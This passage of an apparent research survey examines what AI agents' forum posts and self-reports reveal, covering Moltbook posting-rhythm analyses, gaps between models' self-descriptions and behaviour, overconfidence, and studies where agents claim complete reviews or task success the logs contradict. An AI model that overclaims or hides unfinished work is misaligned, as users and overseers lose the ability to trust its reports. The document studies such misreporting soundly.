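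They also allow a partial exception for very fast reactions. Suppose a company releases a tool at noon and an agent posts about it ten seconds later. Nobody could have read the news, written an instruction and sent it in that time, so the post is more likely to be autonomous. A slow reaction doesn't show whether a person prompted the post, because the agent may not have checked in yet.

The exception is narrower than it seems because a fast reaction rules out only live dictation. The operator could have told the agent weeks earlier to post about every release from that company, and the conjecture is about this kind of advance direction. Fast reactions are also common on Moltbook. Holtz found that half of the posts that received any comment got their first within 24 seconds.

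When estimating what agents can do, whether a post is true often matters more than who directed it. Ines could dictate an accurate report of what Wren did, and an agent acting alone can write a false one. Who directed the posts matters more when deciding how many separate events a count represents. Thirty mentions from thirty unconnected agents are much better evidence of spread than thirty that one operator arranged.

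### Human prompting and the rhythm of posts

Li's test for human prompting relies on the scheduled check-ins. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while people prompt their agents at irregular times. Li measures this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. If Wren's posts come 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours apart, the coefficient is about 0.2. If they come 1, 1, 2, 2 and 24 hours apart, it is above 1.5. Li takes a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence.

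The method can classify only agents with at least five posts, which were 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in Li's data. It classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. A version of the paper from five days earlier reported 26.5% and 36.8%. Li attributes the difference to a longer observation period and to leaving out the times of comments. Because the shares change this much with the counting rules, they are not firm estimates of how many agents act alone.

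The thresholds also depend on autonomous agents posting at nearly every check-in, but Moltbook's instructions rank new posts last. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its check-ins, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its check-ins has a coefficient of 0.71, and it would have to post on more than three quarters of them to get below 0.5. Many fully automatic agents would therefore fall in Li's middle group, and their coefficients could be even higher if their owners switch off their computers at night.

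Gaps in the data have the same effect. Li's collection, which Li describes as exhaustive, contains 226,938 posts up to February 10, but Zerhoudi and colleagues put the forum's total at about 717,541 for a period ending February 8. If the missing posts were scattered at random, an agent that posted exactly every four hours would score about 0.83.

Irregular timing can also come from software. *Form Without Function* (2026) applied the same statistic to the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of its data. It classed 99 of them as irregular, though most of their actions followed each other far too quickly for a person. One agent produced 58,995 actions with a median gap of 12 milliseconds. These figures include comments, which Li leaves out.

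### The 44-hour shutdown

Li looked for other evidence to support the classification. In the earlier version, agents with irregular timing were more likely to have owners without Twitter followers and to write promotional text. Neither pattern held in the larger dataset, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from an outage.

After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and returned on February 3. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects groups differently without a researcher arranging it. The restart cancelled every agent's credentials and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, so agents with attentive operators should have come back first. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

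But the outage alone could have produced this result. An agent with ten intervals of exactly four hours between posts and one 48-hour gap while the forum was down would have a coefficient of about 1.6. That is well inside the human-influenced range, although the agent's schedule never changed. Li's published procedure removes intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the outage. Agents that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would look irregular even if they were fully automatic.

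The paper has other inconsistencies. The 36.9% baseline fits the earlier version's figure of 36.8%, but the contrast is weaker against the later figure of 54.8%. Li writes that regular posting rose after the restart because scheduled agents needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the premise of the experiment. Li also gives two start dates for the outage. February 1 fits the 44-hour length, while the afternoon of January 31 would make it 68 hours long, and 10a Labs recorded new spam on the forum that evening. Li completed the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

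### The four accounts behind 32% of the comments

Timing is a much better way to detect accounts that work together. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's first collection (131,399 of 405,707). Nearly all of their comments with readable timestamps date from February 5. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script.

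The 32.4% is the accounts' share of the comments Li collected. Their share of all comments on Moltbook may have been much smaller, since the forum had about 3.86 million by February 10. The case still shows why timing is useful, because the accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents and a filter for repeated text would probably have missed them.

The method can't classify individual posts, and it leaves out the 82% of agents that wrote fewer than five posts. Li also concedes that an operator could make an agent appear autonomous by scheduling a dictated advertisement every four hours.

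### Token operations, duplicates and shared owners

Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the first 61 days of the forum Moltbook and classed 62.8% as token operations rather than conversation. Most of these are a short line of structured data that claims units of a cryptocurrency token, such as 100 units of CLAW. Software outside Moltbook reads the posts and credits the tokens.

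In this unusual case, agents perform token operations by posting, so counting the posts comes close to counting use. The count provides little information about other abilities, because 63.7% of the agents that posted published only token operations.

These posts also distort the share of posts that mention a tool, which researchers might track to correct for the forum's growth. On February 9, token operations made up 96% of the day's 371,221 posts. If 1% of the other posts had mentioned a calendar skill, that would have been 0.04% of the total. By March, token operations made up about half of posts, so the same 1% would have been 0.5% of the total. The skill would seem twelve times as popular, even though the same share of the other posts mentioned it.

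A broad filter for token posts also removes conversation. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) flagged 64.1% of posts over 78 days as related to cryptocurrency, using patterns that also match ordinary discussion of wallets and trading. A researcher who dropped all of these posts would lose many real mentions of trading tools.

Estimates of duplication depend on how a duplicate is defined. Zerhoudi and colleagues matched both title and body and found that 32.9% of posts were duplicates. Holtz, who included comments, found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates, several of them advertising cryptocurrency, accounted for 16.1% of all messages. Gautam and colleagues flagged only 14.3% of posts, but they counted a post as a duplicate only if the same agent had used the same title before. Their rule would miss a template that a thousand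 agents each posted once. Such a template is the most misleading kind of duplicate for anyone measuring spread, because it looks like a thousand separate adopters.

Those thousand agents might belong to very few people. Early figures showed 1.5 million registrations and 17,000 owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Li reports that these figures came from Moltbook's database, which researchers at the security company Wiz had found open to anyone. The forum had no rate limit, so an operator could register any number of agents with a simple loop.

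The average probably overstates how concentrated ownership is among agents that post regularly. Each of the 845 agents that Lai and colleagues considered for their survey belonged to a different X account. For other agents, it would help to count owners instead of agents, but people can open extra accounts. Of the 18,651 owner accounts that Li examined, 30.9% had no followers. Similar names may also indicate shared ownership. In Li's first collection, 31% of agents belonged to groups with the same base name, and the largest group had 167 agents named some version of "coalition_node".

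### Agents that use tools and never post

Dictation, spam and duplicates all add mentions without use. The opposite error comes from agents that use tools and never write about them.

Low posting rates alone make it likely that agents have tools they never mention. The median agent in Ayan's collection posted three times, and 28.7% posted only once. If an agent has ten working tools and devotes each of its three posts to a different one, it never mentions the other seven. An agent that spends its check-ins replying to others, as Moltbook's instructions encourage, may not announce any of its tools.

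Operators can also make their agents quiet. Wilson and colleagues used only a personality file to get an agent to average nine words at a time. One of the agents in the study by Lai and colleagues said, "I wait until I have something that feels true." An agent with that habit would post about few of its calendar updates. A company that runs agents on its internal systems may have no reason to give them a Moltbook account.

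Privacy concerns may also keep an agent from posting about a tool. Zerhoudi and colleagues used text patterns to flag 26.8% of posts as disclosing private information, such as credentials, locations or the operator's identity. The patterns are rough, but an operator who learned of even a few such leaks might forbid all posts about work. Naming a tool also gives attackers a hint about what an agent can access, and 10a Labs found a post that asked other agents for their secret keys. Ines might let Wren discuss philosophy but forbid any mention of her pupils, in which case the skill Wren uses most would be the least likely to appear on the forum.

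Public posts can't be used to measure how often agents use a tool without mentioning it. An agent that uses a calendar skill but never mentions it leaves the same public record as an agent without the skill.

Researchers can't safely assume that other agents mention their tools at the same rate as talkative agents, because operators who let their agents speak freely may also choose different tools. The rate probably also varies by tool. If 10% of agents with a poetry skill mention it and 0.5% of agents with a payroll skill do, equal numbers of mentions would mean that twenty times as many agents have the payroll skill.

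## Do language models describe their own traits and abilities accurately?

Even if nobody dictated Wren's post about its calendar skill, the post can be wrong, because the model behind Wren may describe itself inaccurately. A self-report is what a model or agent says about its own traits, abilities or actions.

Some self-reports are easy to get right. Wren can correctly report having a calendar tool, because the model's input includes a list of its tools. The list contains no information about how careful Wren is with bookings or how often they are correct.

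To test self-reports, researchers ask several models about a trait and then observe how each one behaves. They check whether the models whose answers indicate more of the trait also show more of it in their behavior. They usually express the agreement as a correlation, which is 1 if the two measurements rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### A questionnaire written for language models

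Many earlier studies gave models human personality tests. When the answers failed to predict behaviour, it could have been because traits such as extraversion don't describe how models differ. To rule that out, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 new items about things some models do more than others, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

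Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. For 240 items they rated a statement on a five-point scale, and for the other 60 they chose one of four responses to a scenario. Contreras then grouped the statements that models tended to answer alike, which produced five scales from 100 of the statements: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

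To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model reply five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits. Three language-model judges between them rated all 2,500.

The people and the judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

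Disagreement among the raters can't explain the low correlation. Noisy ratings weaken any correlation, but Contreras estimated that the noise here would still have allowed correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. People rated guardedness the most reliably, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Because there were only 25 models, the estimates for single traits are imprecise, with an interval for responsiveness of −0.21 to 0.46, and only the average is precise enough to rule out a moderate link.

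People don't report their own behaviour very accurately either. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Parry, Davidson and colleagues compared how much people said they used digital media with logs of their actual use, and found a correlation of about 0.38. They concluded that this was weak enough to cast doubt on studies that rely on self-reports alone. The comparison with models is rough, because the logs recorded minutes of use, whereas Contreras's raters judged style.

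### Consistent answers and accurate answers

All five scales in Contreras's questionnaire had very high internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of how closely the items on a scale correlate, was at least 0.930 for each.

Standardised alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r: α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The responsiveness scale has 29 items, so its alpha would be 0.93 even if the answers correlated at only 0.3 on average.

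The formula for alpha doesn't include behaviour. If training leads some models to present themselves as more helpful than others do, their answers to all 29 items will shift together and alpha will be high, whether or not their replies are any more helpful. Contreras suggests that training does something like this, giving models a coherent way of describing themselves without making their behaviour match it. To detect the mismatch, researchers need a convergent test, which compares two different measures of the same thing.

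The self-reports weren't even consistent across formats. The scenario items covered the same tendencies as the statements, but the models' order on the scenario items was unrelated to their order on the statements (the average correlation was −0.07). Part of the gap between self-report and behaviour may therefore come from comparing a questionnaire with a chat, as Contreras acknowledges. The same model might also describe itself differently in a forum post, which is another format.

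Verbosity is a partial exception. Models' self-reports of it correlated at 0.40 with the human ratings, which is 71% of the highest value the noise allowed, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Verbosity is easy to observe, and self-reports of it may be less biased than those of caution, which training encourages. But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). It predicted somewhat better how often the model offered unrequested further help (0.35).

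The result for responsiveness is a reason for caution in using one language model to check another's claims. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models, this difference could still be partly due to chance. If it is real, a researcher who asked a model whether agents' posts about themselves were plausible could find good agreement but learn little about what the agents do.

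### Questionnaire statements turned into advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, linked each statement directly to behaviour. They started with 260 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded 155 of them as claims about giving advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented."

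For each claim, a language model wrote 16 scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the claim and one that contradicts it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. Ten people per scenario then chose the better action, and 25 models each gave their advice 20 times.

In one scenario, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who rated the scenario preferred to wait, but the model Grok 4 recommended booking. Even some frontier models went against a strong human consensus in 15–20% of cases. When people were evenly divided, a model typically gave the same advice more than 90% of the time.

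For the comparison with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because an obviously right answer might have hidden a model's own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of a seven-point impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

This contrast is weaker than it seems, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply any particular share of impulsive advice, and that share depends partly on how attractive each scenario makes the impulsive option. The ranking of the models is better evidence because it doesn't require the two scales to match. Models that claimed more of a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within single models, too, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less advice consistent with it.

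### Is the description about the model itself?

A language model's self-report can be accurate without self-knowledge. If most AI assistants give in when users object to a correct answer, a model can often correctly predict that it will too, using only general information about assistants.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, separated the two kinds of knowledge using nine behavioural evaluations, which covered topics such as lying under pressure, breaking rules while using tools, and accuracy in academic subjects. Models predicted how often they would show a given behaviour under different conditions. In one evaluation, the models estimated how often they would abandon a correct answer in each of several subjects.

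When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well (0.28). What other models wrote about themselves predicted it better (0.35), and an average of how other models had behaved predicted it best (0.53).

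The only clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

An agent that writes that it is good at research may therefore be repeating what people generally say about AI assistants. Such claims can be accurate enough where models are alike. In the test of academic subjects, only about 4% of the reliable variation between conditions was specific to a model, because models find much the same subjects hard. In the evaluations of rule-breaking with tools, which are closer to the work of deployed agents, the share reached about 97%, so general knowledge about AI assistants is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves.

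There is also evidence that models can have some self-knowledge. As Lindsey recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which suggests that a model can draw on information about itself that other models lack. Blandfort and Pawar improved some self-predictions by training models on records of their own behaviour, but the gains were narrow. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

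### Predicting success at a task

Abilities are easier to check than traits when a task has a clear test of success. Researchers ask a model how likely it is to succeed, then let it try. If its estimates average 80% and it succeeds 40% of the time, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. The estimates may still be useful if they are higher for the tasks it solves. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

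Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could predict their own success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although the Claude models did improve.

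Two later studies used longer tasks that require an agent to use tools. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software projects. Before each attempt, an agent built on the same model read the code and estimated the chance of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gave models only the descriptions of command-line tasks from two collections, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the average prediction next to the actual success rate. In most rows, the prediction is the reported success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

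| Study | Tasks | Model | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% |
| | | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% |
| | | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% |
| | | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% |
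| | | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% |

The models' predictions differ much less than their abilities do. On TBLite, GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 percentage points higher than that of Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, but its predicted success rate was only 6 points higher. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A count of agents that claimed they could do this task would have included both.

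The three models on SWE-bench Pro also sorted the tasks poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, penalises both overconfidence and poor sorting. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. All three models did worse than this, scoring between 0.33 and 0.77. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, which is better than always answering 50%.

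A model can become less overconfident without getting better at predicting which tasks it will fail. According to Suvarna and colleagues, the best systems now solve 87.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A system that succeeds that often and predicts an 87% chance of success for every task is almost perfectly calibrated on average, but its predictions don't separate the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. AUROC measures that separation, so for newer models it is more informative than the gap between predicted and actual success rates.

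### Evidence of better self-knowledge

Models predict their own success well on some tasks. On one task that Suvarna and colleagues describe, GLM-5.2 predicted a 96% success rate and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models were about as good as people, or better, at judging which trivia questions and drawings they would get right.

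Some models also learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but only about half by the fifth. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by turning down more work, and they became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. A deployed agent could learn this way only if it found out about its failures, and Wren, for instance, might never find out that a child turned up an hour early.

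The wording of the question matters too. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to rate their own answers on 38 kinds of task, usually after answering. Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted errors better than ratings of confidence. Using each model's most predictive rating instead of its confidence raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average. Some of that gain comes from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but effort ratings also added information when combined with confidence ratings.

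Specific judgements seem more reliable than general ones. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a task description, predicted success comparatively poorly. Their answers to individual cases were more informative, because the models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities. A post in which an agent writes that it can manage calendars is more like a general self-rating.

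A model can also identify some of its limits but fail to act on them. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 mostly older models, whose stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 8 to 53 points on average. The models could partly identify their weak subjects. Yet when part of a task fell in a weak subject, they attempted it and got it wrong 60% of the time, although they could have used a tool or asked for help. Giving them their past scores made no significant difference. When separate software used the scores to decide what the models could attempt, the rate fell to 14%. The counting rule explains part of that fall, because a task the model hands over can't count as a failure.

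### Profiles and posts on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook also describe themselves in their profiles. *Form Without Function* compares these descriptions with what the agents posted. Most profiles contained only a short tagline, and 62.0% of agents presented themselves as related to AI or technology. Word overlap between an agent's profile and its posts averaged 2.3%, and 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile. The paper concludes that profiles rarely predict behaviour.

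Both figures may understate the agreement, since a short profile can by itself produce a low overlap score. The score is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If Wren's profile has 10 distinct words and its posts have 400, including all 10 from the profile, the index is only 2.5%. It would be lower still if the profile used "scheduling" and the posts used "calendars" instead, because the index doesn't count related words as matches.

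The community measure has a different problem, which is that agents can write about the subjects in their profiles without posting in a matching community. A community called "general" received 63.4% of all posts, and it was the only one named in the code examples in Moltbook's instructions. An agent that presents itself as a scheduling assistant and writes about scheduling there is counted as not having posted in a matching community. Community names were also a poor guide to content. AI and technology was the most common topic in 79.7% of the communities with enough posts to analyse, including the one called "philosophy". Many of the agents with AI-related profiles may therefore have written about the subjects their profiles named.

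Even a perfect match would only show that an agent's writing is consistent, because the behaviour in this comparison is itself text.

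## When an agent says it did something, how often did it?

Harnesses log agents' tool calls, so researchers don't have to rely on an agent's writing to check whether it did the work it reported. Suppose Ines asks Wren to move 30 piano lessons to the summer timetable, and Wren moves 22. If Wren then tells her that it moved all 30, it has overclaimed, meaning it reported work that the log shows it did not do. Wren could also write that the summer timetable is ready without mentioning the other eight lessons. Ines would learn from Wren's report that the work is unfinished only if Wren admitted that those eight still need moving.

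### Reviews with unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do each of these things. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews at least 100 files and writes a one-page brief. Three involve code: auditing the security of a billing service, looking for weaknesses in an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent vets mathematical proofs or plans a software team's work from its backlog. Each task's files fit into the context window of every proprietary model tested, so those models didn't have to skip any for lack of room. The agent is also prompted to report how it scoped its review.

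Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers computed coverage from the tool calls, using a lenient rule. A file counted as read if a tool's output included at least one line that appears in no other file. A keyword search that returned one such line was therefore enough, but seeing only the file's name was not. Files read by an agent's subagents (other agents to which it delegated work) also counted. A language model then compared each report with the list of unread files and classified what the agent had said about coverage.

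Even by this rule, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, for a total of 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 152.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Gap undisclosed | Misleading in total |
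|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
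| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, whereas Claude Opus 5 always either made a false claim or admitted the gap. Someone who checked only explicit claims would think Grok-4.6 was more reliable, although its reports were misleading more often.

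These percentages are shares of incomplete runs, but someone reading an agent's report wants to know how likely its claim is to be true. Smyth and colleagues don't say how many of the 366 runs that touched every file also claimed a complete review. If all of them did, there were 775 such claims and 47% were true, so 47% is an upper limit. The limit would be lower if a complete review required seeing every distinctive line, since agents did that in only 19.3% of all runs. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, and the false claims did not come mainly from agents that had overlooked a file or two.

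Each collection also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response disabled. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Much of this difference comes from what the agents had read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

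The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, at 76.8%. Claims of completeness were often false, but they were still somewhat informative, because the agents that made them found more of the defects on average than those that admitted a gap. Part of the difference comes from the proof review, where admissions were more common and the defects were harder to find.

Smyth and colleagues refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They made the tasks demanding on purpose, because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews, and shorter jobs may produce far fewer.

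In a second experiment, the researchers required six of the models to use subagents and compared them with the same models working alone. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Delegation therefore reduced the number of misleading reviews only because it left fewer reviews incomplete.

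### Success claims checked against a database

An agent can carry out every step it reports and still fail at its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but its environment contradicts the claim. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the database contains no refund. Software can detect this by comparing the database at the end of the run with the state the task should have produced.

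Advani analyzed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, by models from eight families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. He sorted the agents' closing messages by their wording into claims of success, admissions of failure and unclear cases, and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. Agents claimed success in 45% of the runs they failed for the airline and 48% for the retailer, though his introduction gives the range as 44–52%. For the telecom company, they did so in only 3% of failed runs.

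In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check and change the system, so a false claim is easy to expose. Advani suggests that such independent checks may discourage false success. He had only one such setting, with 15 false successes, and the telecom tasks may differ from the others in other ways too.

Most claims of success in tau2-bench were still true, because the agents completed 82% of the tasks. If an agent succeeds in a share s of its attempts and always says so, and also claims success in a share c of its failures, then the share of its claims that are true is s/(s + (1 − s)c). With c at 0.5, this is 95% for tasks the agent completes 90% of the time and 46% for tasks it completes 30% of the time. A claim to have done a difficult task therefore deserves more doubt than a claim to have done a routine one, even from the same agent.

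Advani found a higher share of false success in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as shopping, payments and music. Agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded success. This excludes two of the four agent designs because they record success whenever they finish, whatever the result. The models were also old, among them GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the 75.8% is not an estimate for current agents. The figure is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an agent's wording.

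### Coding agents at work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for similar problems in 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes of what they call misalignment, in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

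That percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, so even if each occurred in a different session, at most 17.7% of sessions had one of them. The true share of sessions with a false report could be higher, because the study includes only false reports that a developer noticed and objected to in the chat.

Inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so the larger share doesn't establish that agents misreported their work more often. When Tang and colleagues analysed sessions in code editors and on the command line separately, the growth in share was not statistically significant in either group.

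In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, instead of relying on complaints. They compared each report with the agent's earlier messages and tool calls, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Their definition of unfaithful is broader than overclaiming, because it includes claims that go beyond the agent's evidence but might be true. A report can contain many claims, so the share of individual claims that were unfaithful is probably much lower.

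Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated success. In one case, a developer reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. But its code discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had edited the files as it said, and only its claim about the result was false.

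Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. If posts follow the same pattern, an agent that says it couldn't get a skill to work is more believable than one that says it could.

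Reports also leave out most of what agents do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and found that an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. Their method matches each claim to at most one action, and sessions with tool calls averaged 65 of them, so a short report was bound to score low. If Wren makes 22 calendar calls and writes "I moved the lessons in the calendar", the method counts 21 omitted actions, although the report covers the only tool Wren used. Reports probably omit a smaller share of tools than of actions. Still, a tool's absence from a report is weak evidence that the agent didn't use it.

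### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about agents, and extracted 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 679 of them (10.3%), users wrote that an agent had misreported its actions, and in 204 (3.1%) that it had misreported its tools or capabilities. One user's agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. Agents can therefore understate their tools as well as overstate them, and an agent may fail to mention a tool because it wrongly treats it as unavailable.

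Mittal and colleagues caution that Reddit counts do not measure how common a failure is. They described 23 kinds of failure to 73 experienced users and asked whether each had happened to them. The ranking by Reddit reports had almost no relation to the ranking by experience (rank correlation 0.03), though only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so noise could hide a modest relation. Even so, the study directly compares a count of public posts with the events they describe. The count tracked those events poorly even though the posters were people, who could remember and choose what to write about.

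### Can another model spot the false claims?

Advani tested whether language models could tell agents' false reports of success from true ones, which would help a researcher with thousands of reports decide which to believe. He tried five models with several sets of instructions. None had an AUROC above 0.64 on tau2-bench, even when he gave them the correct requirements for each task. Guessing scores 0.5.

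The judges responded to tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated transcripts with confident closing phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than transcripts with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. An agent that falsely announces a refund uses the same phrases as one that has paid it. In AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success.

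A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled runs did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen. When each method could send 10% of runs to a human reviewer, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa.

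Advani's judges were mostly older models, and newer ones can do well when given the agent's records. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra list the checkable claims in each coding report and compare them with the log. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims.

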